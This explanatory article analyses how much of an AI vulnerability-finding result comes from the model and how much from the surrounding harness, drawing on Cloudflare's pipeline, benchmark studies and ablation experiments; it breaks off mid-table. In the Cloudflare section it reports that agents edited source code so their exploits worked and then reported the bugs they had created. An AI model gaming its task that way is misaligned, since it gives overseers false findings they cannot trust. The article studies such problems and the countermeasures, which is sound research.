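# Separating harness and model contributions in AI vulnerability-finding results

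## What produces a vulnerability finding, and what it means to credit the model

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of language models to find security flaws in software. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text and code, that takes text in and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a command on its own, so engineers build a second program around it, called the harness, which feeds it source code, runs the commands it writes, stores its notes and controls when the search stops. When a company announces that its model has found several hundred flaws, that number also depends on the harness, the money spent, the people who steered the search and the code they chose to search. Forecasters trying to predict what the next model will do and officials trying to judge how dangerous the current one is both need a way to tell how much of the number is due to the model.

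### Vulnerabilities, fuzzing and proof

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system runs at all). The program keeps an international catalogue of such flaws and gives each one a CVE ID, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* defines the term as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. In everyday use, "zero-day" also means the unknown flaw itself.

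Fuzzing is an older automatic way of finding flaws, in which a program is given huge numbers of slightly damaged inputs to see which ones crash it. Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tried fuzzing on Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read the memory of servers and that had gone unnoticed for two years. He took the last vulnerable version and a free fuzzer, american fuzzy lop, which detects inputs that send the program down a new path and alters them further. The fuzzer could only alter files, but the flaw was in the handling of network messages, so Böck wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL exchange messages, one of which is read from a file. After about six hours the fuzzer produced a crash. The file that caused it is a proof-of-concept input, meaning one that triggers the flaw on demand, so anybody can check the claim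 by running it.

Heartbleed makes a program read past the end of a block of memory, normally without crashing. Böck got his crash because he had compiled OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program's use of memory and halts it at the first bad access. Its output described a read of 32,768 bytes running past the end of a 17,736-byte block and named the function responsible. LLVM's documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of a factor of two and says users should not expect false alarms. A tool like this is an oracle, an automatic check that a reported bug is real. AddressSanitizer covers only memory errors, so if a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, a person or a second model has to judge whether the behaviour is a flaw.

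Below, "harness" means the program around a language model. People who work on fuzzing also use the word for a much smaller program, a wrapper that sets up a library and then passes random inputs to its functions. Sherman and Nagy's *No Harness, No Problem* uses it in this sense, and Böck's setup, in which OpenSSL communicates with itself, is a harness of this kind.

### One harness, stage by stage

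Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that the internet infrastructure company has run on 128 of its own code repositories. It started as a file of about 450 lines of instructions for a coding agent, which is a model that reads files and runs commands in a loop. The agent followed the instructions in a single session. After an hour or so, the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) filled up and it lost track of bugs it had already found. A crash meant starting again. One run found only about half the bugs that several runs would find together. Cloudflare's earlier post *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that one agent session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line repository.

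Engineers then gave each phase its own agent and added a database and a scheduling program. Going from the first session to the full fleet took about six weeks.

| Stage | What the model does | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Recon: choosing where to look | Reads the repository, maps where outside input enters, writes a threat model, invents attack classes particular to that code | Saves the map and the task queue |
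| Hunt: forming and testing a hypothesis | Looks for one class of attack in one area, compiles pieces of the program, attacks them, writes a demonstrating test and a draft patch | Supplies an isolated place to run things, caps the tasks per repository, requeues any hunt that ends with no findings |
| Validate: adversarial review | A separate agent tries to disprove the finding | Checks beforehand that the cited files exist and that the patch and test parse |
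| Gapfill, Trace, Feedback | Write new tasks for thinly covered areas and for other repositories that use the flawed code; rewrite queued prompts after failures | Keeps the queue, and an index linking code across repositories |
| Dedup: removing duplicates | Judges whether two findings have the same root cause | Does part of the grouping by fixed rules |
| Report | Nothing | A script writes it |

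The surviving findings go into a second system, which runs on a different model. This system also has to identify duplicates, but the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of findings. Plain code therefore indexes the files, functions and unusual words in each finding and shortlists likely matches, and the model compares only those. Another agent searches internal documents and configuration to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service. A third agent adapts the patch. Code then checks that the test fails before the patch and passes after it, and a person reviews the change before it is merged.

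Some of these rules exist because of what agents did without them. An agent would edit the source code to make its exploit work, then report the bug it had created. Cloudflare now requires every test to run against the untouched code, and a hunting agent must state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it can file anything. Both rules change the quality of the output without changing the model. Tasks can also move from one column of the table to the other. In the May 2026 version of the pipeline, an agent wrote the final report, but by June a script did.

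The number of findings depends on which stage of the pipeline is counted. Cloudflare's discovery harness had produced 20,799 raw candidates by June, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong repository left 7,245 for engineers to act on. Nobody has a list of all the real bugs in the code, so Cloudflare doesn't estimate how many the system misses.

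Cloudflare's account is good first-hand evidence of how such a system works. It is weaker evidence for the company's view that the harness deserves more emphasis than the model, because it describes a pipeline rather than a controlled comparison, and Cloudflare offers customers a vulnerability-discovery service that it links to this pipeline.

### Five inputs and a baseline

One can write the result of a search as a function of five inputs:

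R = f(M, H, B, S, T)

R is the result the search is meant to produce, such as the number of confirmed bugs or the probability of finding one particular bug. M is the model, and H is the harness, including its prompts. B is the budget. Cloudflare spends nearly all of it on the hunt stage, and each extra pass over a repository costs about half as much as the first. S is human steering. At Cloudflare, people chose the repositories, adjusted the original instructions until they produced real bugs, and still respond to a "wishlist" where agents request things they lack. Agents had written to it 25,472 times by June, including one request for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm an exploit. T is the target code. Cloudflare saw consistently more false positives in projects written in languages such as C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Since two identical runs can turn up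 different bugs, R is best treated as an average over runs.

What would it mean to say how much M contributed? Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, offers a definition from the philosophy of science that carries over well. Take the size of the effect with the cause in place, and subtract the size it would have had with the cause at some baseline level and the background conditions unchanged. For a model M and a baseline model M₀ that gives

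contribution of M relative to M₀ = f(M, H, B, S, T) − f(M₀, H, B, S, T)

A definition of the model's contribution has to include the baseline it is measured against, and leaving that out causes much of the confusion in this area. Removing a component entirely is an obvious baseline but a poor one, because it can give both the model and the harness all the credit. Cloudflare's pipeline finds nothing without the model, and it also finds nothing without the harness, because the model then has no code to read.

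Northcott discusses an example that shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands by with a revolver. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with neither man firing, but none compared with Watson firing instead. Similarly, if a model finds a bug that its predecessor would also have found in the same harness and at the same cost, it makes no difference compared with using the predecessor, even if it makes all the difference compared with using neither model.

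The same definition works for part of the harness. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) use "harness" more narrowly, for the machinery that gives a model its tools and memory, and call the written audit procedure a "playbook". (Both are harness under the wider definition.) They kept OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its Codex machinery fixed and replaced an empty playbook with one built by an automated loop from earlier failures. Out of 371 test vulnerabilities, the number the agent exploited from start to finish rose from 4 to 23. The playbook therefore contributed 19 exploits, a figure that is defined only relative to an empty playbook and for that model, machinery and set of targets.

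Background conditions can be hard to hold constant, even when two models run in the same harness. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, to help rework its harnesses to suit that model's strengths. If someone now tested another model in one of those harnesses, the harness would suit Mythos Preview better, and some of the measured difference between the models would come from that fit.

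### Main effects and interaction

Suppose a team tests two models in two harnesses, with the same budget, people and code each time, and counts confirmed bugs. The figures are invented.

| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 | 4 |
| Newer model | 6 | 20 |

The newer model adds 4 bugs in the simple harness and 16 in the elaborate one. The main effect of the model is the average of the two, 10. The elaborate harness adds 2 bugs with the older model and 14 with the newer, so the main effect of the harness is 8. The interaction is how much the effect of one part depends on the other. Here it is 12 bugs, the difference between 16 and 4 or, equally, between 14 and 2. If the newer model had found 8 bugs in the elaborate harness instead of 20, it would have added 4 bugs in both harnesses and the interaction would have been zero.

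Published experiments usually measure effects from the overall average instead. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, treats each score as the sum of a grand mean, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction term and the variation between repeated runs. In the invented table, the grand mean is 8. The newer model's average is 5 above that and the elaborate harness's is 4 above, so adding both effects to the grand mean gives 17. The actual figure for the pair is 20, so their interaction term is 3.

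### Why no single percentage exists

Suppose the team now moves from the older model in the simple harness to the newer model in the elaborate one, and the number of bugs it finds rises from 2 to 20. What percentage of the 18 extra bugs is due to the model?

If the team upgrades the model first, the model adds 4 bugs and the harness then adds 14, so the model's share is 22%. If it upgrades the harness first, the harness adds 2 and the model then adds 16, so the model's share is 89%. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers. Averaging the model's contribution over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives a single figure of 56%, but that figure doesn't correspond to any upgrade the team could actually make.

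Splitting the variance does not help, because someone still has to decide how to assign the interaction. The squared deviations from the grand mean are 100 for the model, 64 for the harness and 36 for the interaction, or 50%, 32% and 18% of the total. *MedicalHarness* includes the interaction in what it calls the harness share, which would be 50% here. A model share calculated the same way would be 68%, and the two shares would total 118% because both include the interaction.

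Geneticists long ago had a similar argument about how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not show who contributed more. Lewontin also objected that a split of variance describes a particular sample and can change when the sample does. Northcott illustrates this with invented corn plants whose height varies by 10 cm across three strains and by 60 cm across three fertilisers. Fertiliser looks far more important, but with three similar fertilisers and three very different strains the ranking could reverse. Similarly, testing several nearly equal models in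 one crude and one excellent harness will tend to make the harness look decisive, while testing models two years apart in two similar harnesses will tend to make the model look more important.

Interactions between harness and model make each one's share of the credit depend on the order of upgrading, and evidence from other kinds of agent work suggests that these interactions are often not small. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific workflows, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither harness was consistently better across the models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark. Neither result comes from vulnerability hunting, so they do not show how large the effect is there, but Cloudflare's pipeline gives a hint. Its hunting agents can start a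 sibling agent when they find something interesting outside their own task, and these siblings account for between almost none and about a fifth of all tasks, depending on the model. A feature that one model hardly uses cannot add much to that model's results, even if it adds more to another's.

Stating a baseline removes the difficulty. In the invented table, a team that already has the elaborate harness finds 16 more bugs by switching to the newer model, and a team with only the simple harness finds 4 more.

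## Running several models in several harnesses

To fill in a table like the invented one above with real numbers, a team has to run every model in every harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *SWE-Test* for one skill that vulnerability discovery depends on, working out what input will make a program reach a particular piece of code.

### The SWE-Test experiment

A branch is a point where a program chooses between two paths, such as an "if" statement. Shi and colleagues ran the fuzzer AFL++ on 16 real C and C++ programs, including PHP, OpenSSL and the font library FreeType. Whenever the fuzzer produced an input that took a branch no earlier input had taken, they recorded the branch and hid the input. This gave them 60 tasks, in each of which an agent receives the program's source code and the location of the branch, and must write an input file that makes the program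 take it. The hidden input proves that a solution exists. The grader runs the program on the agent's file to see whether it takes the branch, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is right.

Reaching a branch is easier to score than finding a vulnerability, but it is a narrower skill. The task specifies which branch to reach, and the code there may have no vulnerability. The scores are evidence about only one part of bug-finding, and a harness could help more or less with that part than with the whole.

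The tasks come in two modes. In the feedback mode, the agent can run a checker that gives each attempt a partial score. An attempt gets up to 1 point for following the right route through the code, 1 point for reaching the function that contains the branch, and 2 for taking the branch. In the no-feedback mode, the agent has to reason from the source code alone. Each agent had one trial of up to 24 hours per task. The model ran at its default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before acting.

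Shi and colleagues tested 15 configurations, which do not form a complete grid. Seven models ran in Claude Code, and five of those also ran in Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness. The other three configurations used harnesses from OpenAI and from two of the models' own makers. The five models that ran in both main harnesses passed these percentages of the tasks in the feedback mode:

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Difference |
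|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0 | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 21.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 10.0 | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0 | 3.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

All five models score lower in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code. Their average falls from 33.0% to 7.2%, a drop of about 26 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in either harness (18 points in Claude Code and 21 in Terminus 2). The ranking also changes. Among these five, GLM-5.2 comes first in Claude Code but scores half as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus 2.

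All five models come from Chinese companies and are fairly close in ability, so the choice of model looks less important than it would with a wider selection. The same is true of the choice of fertiliser in Northcott's example, where the three fertilisers are similar.

Two models passed more tasks in Claude Code than in their own makers' harnesses. Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 13.3% in Qwen Coder. Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% in Claude Code and 16.7% in Kimi Code.

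### Dividing a 40-point gain

Suppose a team switches from GLM-5.1 in Terminus 2 to its successor, GLM-5.2, in Claude Code. Its pass rate rises from 1.7% to 41.7%. The table shows the intermediate pass rate if the team changes the model first and if it changes the harness first.

| Order of change | Points from the model | Points from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 8.3 | 31.7 |
| Harness first | 18.4 | 21.6 |
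| Average of the two (Shapley value) | about 13.4 | about 26.7 |

The model's share of the gain is 21% if the team changes the model first and 46% if it changes the harness first, an average of about a third. The shares differ because the model and harness interact, with the new model adding about 10 points more in Claude Code than in Terminus 2.

On average, the harness seems to have mattered twice as much as the model. In a two-by-two table, the difference between the two average effects always equals the difference between the two configurations with only one upgrade. Here those are the old model in the better harness, at 23.3%, and the new model in the worse harness, at 10.0%. The claim that the harness mattered more therefore rests on 14 passes in one configuration against about 6 in the other.

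With 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, and the usual 95% interval around a score of 41.7% runs from about 30% to 54%. A rough calculation that treats the trials as independent gives these margins:

| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the harness, with GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | ±15 |
| Gain from the harness, with GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | ±11 |
| Gain from the model, in Claude Code | 18.4 | ±16 |
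| Gain from the model, in Terminus 2 | 8.3 | ±8 |
| Harness average minus model average | 13.3 | ±13 |
| Interaction | 10.1 | ±18 |

The harness clearly made a difference for both models. The evidence that it mattered more than the model is borderline, and the data are easily consistent with no interaction between the two. It is also uncertain whether the leading model changes with the harness, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 11-point lead over GLM-5.2 in Terminus 2 has a margin of error of about 13 points. Both harnesses were tested on the same tasks, so comparing results task by task could narrow some of these margins, though repeated trials would help more.

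The pass rates also leave out trials that ended without a valid score. All seven models in Claude Code have the full 60 trials in both modes, but some models in other harnesses do not. Kimi-K2.6's 3.7% in Terminus 2 could be one pass in 27 valid trials or two in 54, and Shi and colleagues count one pass. If the harness caused trials to end without a score, leaving them out makes the harness look better than it was.

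### Effort and feedback

Reasoning effort mattered almost as much as the change of model. Shi and colleagues reran GLM-5.1 in Claude Code at three effort settings. In the feedback mode, it passed 25.0% of the tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high, compared with 23.3% at the default setting. Going from the default to high effort added 15 percentage points, while switching to GLM-5.2 at its own default added 18. The two models' defaults may not involve the same amount of reasoning, so part of the newer model's apparent gain in the table could come from the effort setting.

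The checker is part of the harness under the wide definition, and its feedback helped some models more than others. Among the seven models in Claude Code, it raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 both went from 8.3% to 35.0%. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest of the seven, already passed half the tasks without feedback and gained only 5 points. Feedback helped at both stages of the task. The share of trials that reached the right function rose from 62.6% to 75.2%, and among those trials, the share that also took the branch rose from 30.8% to 48.4%.

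For the five models that ran in both harnesses, the same checker added 21 points on average in Claude Code but only 4 in Terminus 2. Kimi-K2.6 passed fewer tasks in Terminus 2 than in Kimi Code, even though it consulted the checker a median of 25.5 times per trial, against 4 in Kimi Code, and made more than three times as many tool calls. Qwen3.7-Max, by contrast, made fewer calls in Terminus 2 than in Qwen Coder, so the number of actions does not explain the weaker results in Terminus 2.

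### Smaller effects in general coding

Controlled studies of ordinary programming work have mostly found much smaller differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks. With MiniMax M2.5, they solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap between harnesses was 8 points, and its 95% interval just reached zero. Six of the tasks concerned security, but each harness succeeded in only one or two of its 12 attempts at them, too few to compare.

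Token use differed far more. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers measure and bill model use. With either model, OpenCode used about 40 times as many per solved task as Goose. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the possible causes. Goose reports only a total, which for Qwen works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is suspiciously low, since an agent normally sends the conversation so far back to the model at every turn, so Goose may be leaving out text that OpenCode counts.

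Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested two stronger models, each in its maker's harness and in a neutral one, on 80 private tasks that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, a difference of −1.25 points (interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one, a difference of +1.25 points (interval −4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are consistent with a moderate harness effect but rule out one as large as Shi and colleagues measured.

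A small average effect can combine larger effects in opposite directions. In Anthropic's harness, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower on tasks from code repositories and 23.7 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

The neutral harness cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task with GPT-5.5, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus 4.8. Arjmandi had published higher ratios but withdrew them after discovering that the study's software counted some of the neutral harness's tokens twice. With Opus, the neutral harness may even have cost less, because token use wasn't recorded for some runs.

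Neither study shows how much of a harness difference is ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by rerunning unchanged configurations. They tested seven models in three harnesses on 45 difficult coding tasks and counted how often a task switched between pass and fail. At the median, rerunning changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

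Liu and Han did find larger effects for particular pairs of model and harness. On a bigger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A small design difference probably explains the gap. When the model's answer hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts it to continue and OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended with a cut-off answer, and 33 of them failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 difficult tasks, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

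More elaborate harnesses do not reliably help, either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, with three other harnesses on 58 chains of coding tasks. None of the three improved the success rate of any of the four models tested, and in 5 of the 12 comparisons the result was clearly worse.

Harness effects look larger on public leaderboards than in these experiments. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates that SWE-bench leaderboard scores typically vary by 15.6 points across harnesses for the same model and by 12.0 points across models in the same harness. But submitters choose which model-harness pairs to enter and when, and even repeat submissions of the same pair differ by a median of 5.4 points.

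Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) analysed results that the finance software company Ramp published for 13 models, each run in its native harness and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. A linear fit to a general index of model ability accounts for 30% of the variation in the loss (p = 0.051), so a trend at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if there were no relationship. The evidence is suggestive but comes from only 13 models. The native harnesses also differ, so a small loss could just as easily reflect a mediocre native harness as a capable model.

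### Why SWE-Test might differ

The gaps in SWE-Test may be large because it used weaker models. None of the five models in its two main harnesses came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Small models can show equally large gaps on ordinary coding. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) ran three lightweight models in all six of its harnesses on 100 tasks, and each model's success rate varied by 28 to 44 percentage points across harnesses. Some of those harnesses follow a fixed procedure that leaves the model few choices, which accounts for some of the low scores. But large gaps also appeared among harnesses that let the model direct its own work. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 22 in SWE-agent, where GLM-4.7-Flash solved 51.

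Similar evidence comes from real vulnerability hunting. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) gave models either a minimal prompt or a detailed one. The detailed prompt raised GLM-5.1's average from 30.5 to 71.5 confirmed security flaws per run, but GPT-5.5's only from 80.0 to 86.5.

Weak models cannot be the whole explanation, though. Vats and Golev did not use the strongest models available either, and they saw gaps of 8 points at most. Among the five SWE-Test models that ran in both harnesses, GLM-5.2 had the highest score in Claude Code and lost the most points in Terminus 2, while GLM-5.1 had the lowest score and lost fewer. (GLM-5.1 also had fewer points to lose.)

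Another possible cause is the length of the task. Vats and Golev stopped each attempt after 15 minutes and Arjmandi after 20, whereas SWE-Test allowed 24 hours. The longer an agent works, the more its context window fills, and the more the result depends on what the harness keeps, shortens or discards. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this by limiting a model to a small window of 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and stepped in when work stalled raised the number of coding tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. For SWE-Test, this explanation is a conjecture, because Shi and colleagues do not report how often agents in Terminus 2 ran out of context space.

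The third candidate is a bad connection between the harness and the models or the benchmark. Scores of 0.0%, 1.7% and 3.7% are low enough to suggest that something may not have been working properly. Such faults can have a very large effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one. Terminus 2 can run at least one of these models well. *HarnessBridge* (2026) reports a 57.3% success rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus 2 on a general set of command-line tasks, and the same model held up best in Terminus 2 on SWE-Test. The other models may have handled Terminus 2's format badly, but only a close reading of their transcripts could establish that, and the set of transcripts is incomplete.

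A fourth possibility is that security work depends more on the harness than ordinary coding does. Galea Curmi and Wilde's results give some reason to doubt this. They ran 24 pairings of a model with an agent program on one production codebase, all inside the same larger scanning pipeline, and the pairing that confirmed the most security flaws was GLM-5.3 in the very simple mini-SWE-agent. Each model ran in only one agent program, so the study cannot separate the model's contribution from the agent program's, but using a simple agent program evidently did not prevent the model from finding real flaws. Weaker models, long runs and connection faults could together produce the SWE-Test gaps even if security work depends no more on the harness than ordinary coding does. Running a few of the strongest models in both harnesses on the same 60 tasks, several times each, would do much to settle the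 question.

### Three models in one harness

Changing only the model while keeping the harness fixed can't measure the harness's contribution, but it can show whether models find different bugs. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a study in which the company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same hunting framework, code versions and validation process. The models produced 446 reports. After removing duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker could not reach, Echo had 121 distinct potential issues. One issue appeared in all three models' reports, 20 appeared in two models' reports, and 100 appeared in only one model's.

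Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie concludes that a defender using one model might never find a flaw that an attacker finds with another model. That could be true, but the overlap figures alone do not show it, because two runs of the same model also find different bugs.

Suppose three runs of one model search a codebase, and each run independently has a one-in-six chance, p, of finding any given flaw. The probability that exactly one run finds a particular flaw is 3p(1 − p)², or 0.347. For exactly two runs it is 3p²(1 − p), or 0.069, and for all three it is p³, or 0.005. The last column below scales these probabilities to a total of 121 flaws found at least once.

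| How many reported the issue | Echo's three different models | Three runs of one model, in theory |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 99.7 |
| Two | 20 | 19.9 |
| Three | 1 | 1.3 |

The match is so close because one in six is the value that fits Echo's figures. The calculation also assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find, which is unrealistic, since runs would agree more often on easier flaws. Still, it shows that a split of 100, 20 and 1 can arise without any difference between the models.

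Echo's study needs a second run of each model. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of their 24 pairings twice and measured the overlap as the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either. The overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The same measure between different models in Echo's study, pooled over the three possible pairs, is about 0.09. If Echo's models repeat their findings as consistently as those pairings did, the differences between the models are real and large.

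That reading is plausible, but the two studies searched in different ways. Galea Curmi and Wilde's pipeline picks out about 150 suspicious files and gives every model the same ones, which makes their findings overlap more. A framework that lets the model choose where to look in each run would produce less overlap, even between runs of the same model. Cloudflare's early single-session hunts, for instance, each missed many of the bugs that repeat runs found.

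SWE-Test also included an open-ended mode, in which five models each spent 12 hours per program looking for new code paths and bugs. They made 18 confirmed detections of 13 distinct bugs, and at least eight of those bugs were each found by only one model. The models' findings therefore overlapped little in this mode too, but without repeat runs the cause is just as unclear.

Errors among Echo's 121 issues could lower the overlap further, since a false report that passes validation is more likely to come from one model than from three. Echo sent 55 findings rated High or Critical to automated proof-of-concept testing, which confirmed 31 at High severity. Mitchell does not report equivalent tests for the rest.

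Echo also has a commercial interest in the subject. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* identifies it as a software supply chain company. Echo's chief technology officer, Eylam Milner, argues in Mitchell's article that running several models is only the first step, because someone must still validate the findings and deliver fixes. This interest doesn't justify rejecting the counts, but it is a reason to want the repeat runs before accepting the conclusion.

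Echo's hunt cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so a defender could run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times for the price of one Mythos hunt. If much of the disagreement between the models is run-to-run variation, those ten runs might recover a good part of what Mythos finds, but if the models consistently find different bugs, the defender would need to run both.

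## Changing the harness while the model stays fixed

A crossed experiment compares whole harnesses, so it can't show which part of Claude Code made GLM-5.2 four times as successful as it was in Terminus 2. To find that out, researchers keep the model fixed and change the harness piece by piece. They can remove one part from a complete harness (a component ablation), add one part to a simple harness, or let a program try many changes and keep the ones that score best. These methods can produce very different results for the same part.

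### Removing a part and adding it

In this invented example, a model searches a program that contains ten bugs. The model's harness includes a fuzzer and a pattern search, which looks for lines of code that resemble known mistakes.

| Harness | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 2 |
| Pattern search only | 9 |
| Fuzzer only | 9 |
| Both parts | 9 |

An ablation starts from the bottom row, where the harness has both parts. Removing only the fuzzer loses no bugs, because the pattern search finds the same ones, and removing only the pattern search loses none either. Each part therefore looks useless, but removing both would lose seven bugs. Adding either part alone to the top row, which has neither, gains seven bugs. Summing the two gains gives 14, although the parts together add only seven.

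An ablation counts the same gain twice when two parts of a harness depend on each other. For example, a tool that compiles test programs and a debugger that reports how they crash may each be useless without the other. Removing either one then eliminates the pair's whole gain, while adding only one to a bare harness has no effect.

These are also interactions, but between two parts of the harness. Measuring them fully requires testing every combination of parts switched on and off, which takes four configurations for two parts and 1,024 for ten. Most studies therefore test only a few combinations, and their results depend on the baseline they start from.

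### Nine planted bugs and a very small model

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) removed several parts at once from a harness built around Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a 1.2-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. The target was a C program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine bugs, each of a different type, along with safe code that looks dangerous.

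The full pipeline has two phases. In the first, several agents running the same model in different roles examine the source code, helped by handwritten search patterns and a table that maps each match to a bug type. In the second, a fuzzer runs the program under AddressSanitizer, starting from input files the researchers wrote by hand. With seven agents and three rounds, the pipeline found all nine bugs in about four minutes.

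Riegler and colleagues then switched off the handwritten inputs, the search patterns and the table, so the model had to write its own fuzzing inputs. None of those inputs triggered a crash, so the score was 0 out of 9. Some contained placeholder text or the names of constants where the values should have been. The model also flagged six lines of source code as suspicious. Two of those lines held planted bugs, for a score of 2 out of 9, and the model identified the type of one bug correctly.

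A breakdown of the full pipeline's finds shows some real redundancy:

| Which phase found the bug | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing only | 5 |
| Source analysis only | 2 |
| Both | 2 |

If the phases work independently, the pipeline would miss five of its nine bugs without fuzzing and two without source analysis. It would still find the other two with either phase removed. The model's citations were credited with only one bug, login credentials written into the source code. A simple search also found that bug, so the pipeline would probably have scored nine on this target without the citations.

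The score of nine is not a fair estimate of how the pipeline would do elsewhere, because Riegler and colleagues developed it through five versions and tested each on the same nine bugs. To find the last bug, an integer overflow, they had to add a search for that kind of arithmetic. An early version scored a false 100% because the software was reading the names of the bug types from comments in the test program. After they fixed this leak, the pipeline found eight bugs with five agents.

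They argue that the tuning doesn't explain the gap between the two configurations, since no amount of work on the harness would help the model once the handwritten parts are off. That explains why the model found zero bugs without those parts, but the tuning still increased the number found with them, which was nine. On an unfamiliar program, the pipeline might find only four bugs, and the gap would shrink from nine to four.

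The low scores also have problems. Hard-coded credentials never cause a crash, so no configuration could have scored nine when crashes were the measure. With the same configuration, the model correctly cites from zero to four planted bugs per run, so the score of two, which comes from a single run, could have been higher or lower.

Riegler and colleagues did not vary model size, and they say they cannot tell whether a larger model would close the gap without the handwritten parts. They also do not claim that systems matter more than models. Their experiment shows that a pipeline can score 100% with almost no contribution from its model, but it is not evidence that this happens with large models.

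### Giving general agents specialised tools

Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) provide better evidence about large models in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*. They removed tools from a specialised agent and added them to general ones. The specialised agent, SLYP, looks for flaws in closed-source commercial Windows programs and has found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows. They compared it with Codex running GPT-5.4 and with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, each time running SLYP on the same model as the other agent.

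Lee and colleagues looked for race conditions in 20 components of Windows services. Ordinary programs can call these components, which run with higher privileges than the caller. In these race conditions, one request frees memory that another, simultaneous request is still using. Of the 379 functions that a caller can reach, 64 were vulnerable. In the discovery task, an agent had to identify the vulnerable functions. In each of the 40 cases in the validation task, it received one or two vulnerable functions and had to write a program that crashes the live service, with a debugger confirming the cause.

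By default, the general agents could translate machine code into readable code and look up functions by name. SLYP's extra tools trace which functions call which, supply the details needed to start each service, and run test programs on a Windows machine with a debugger attached.

| Model and task | General agent | General agent with SLYP's tools | SLYP without its extra tools | Full SLYP |
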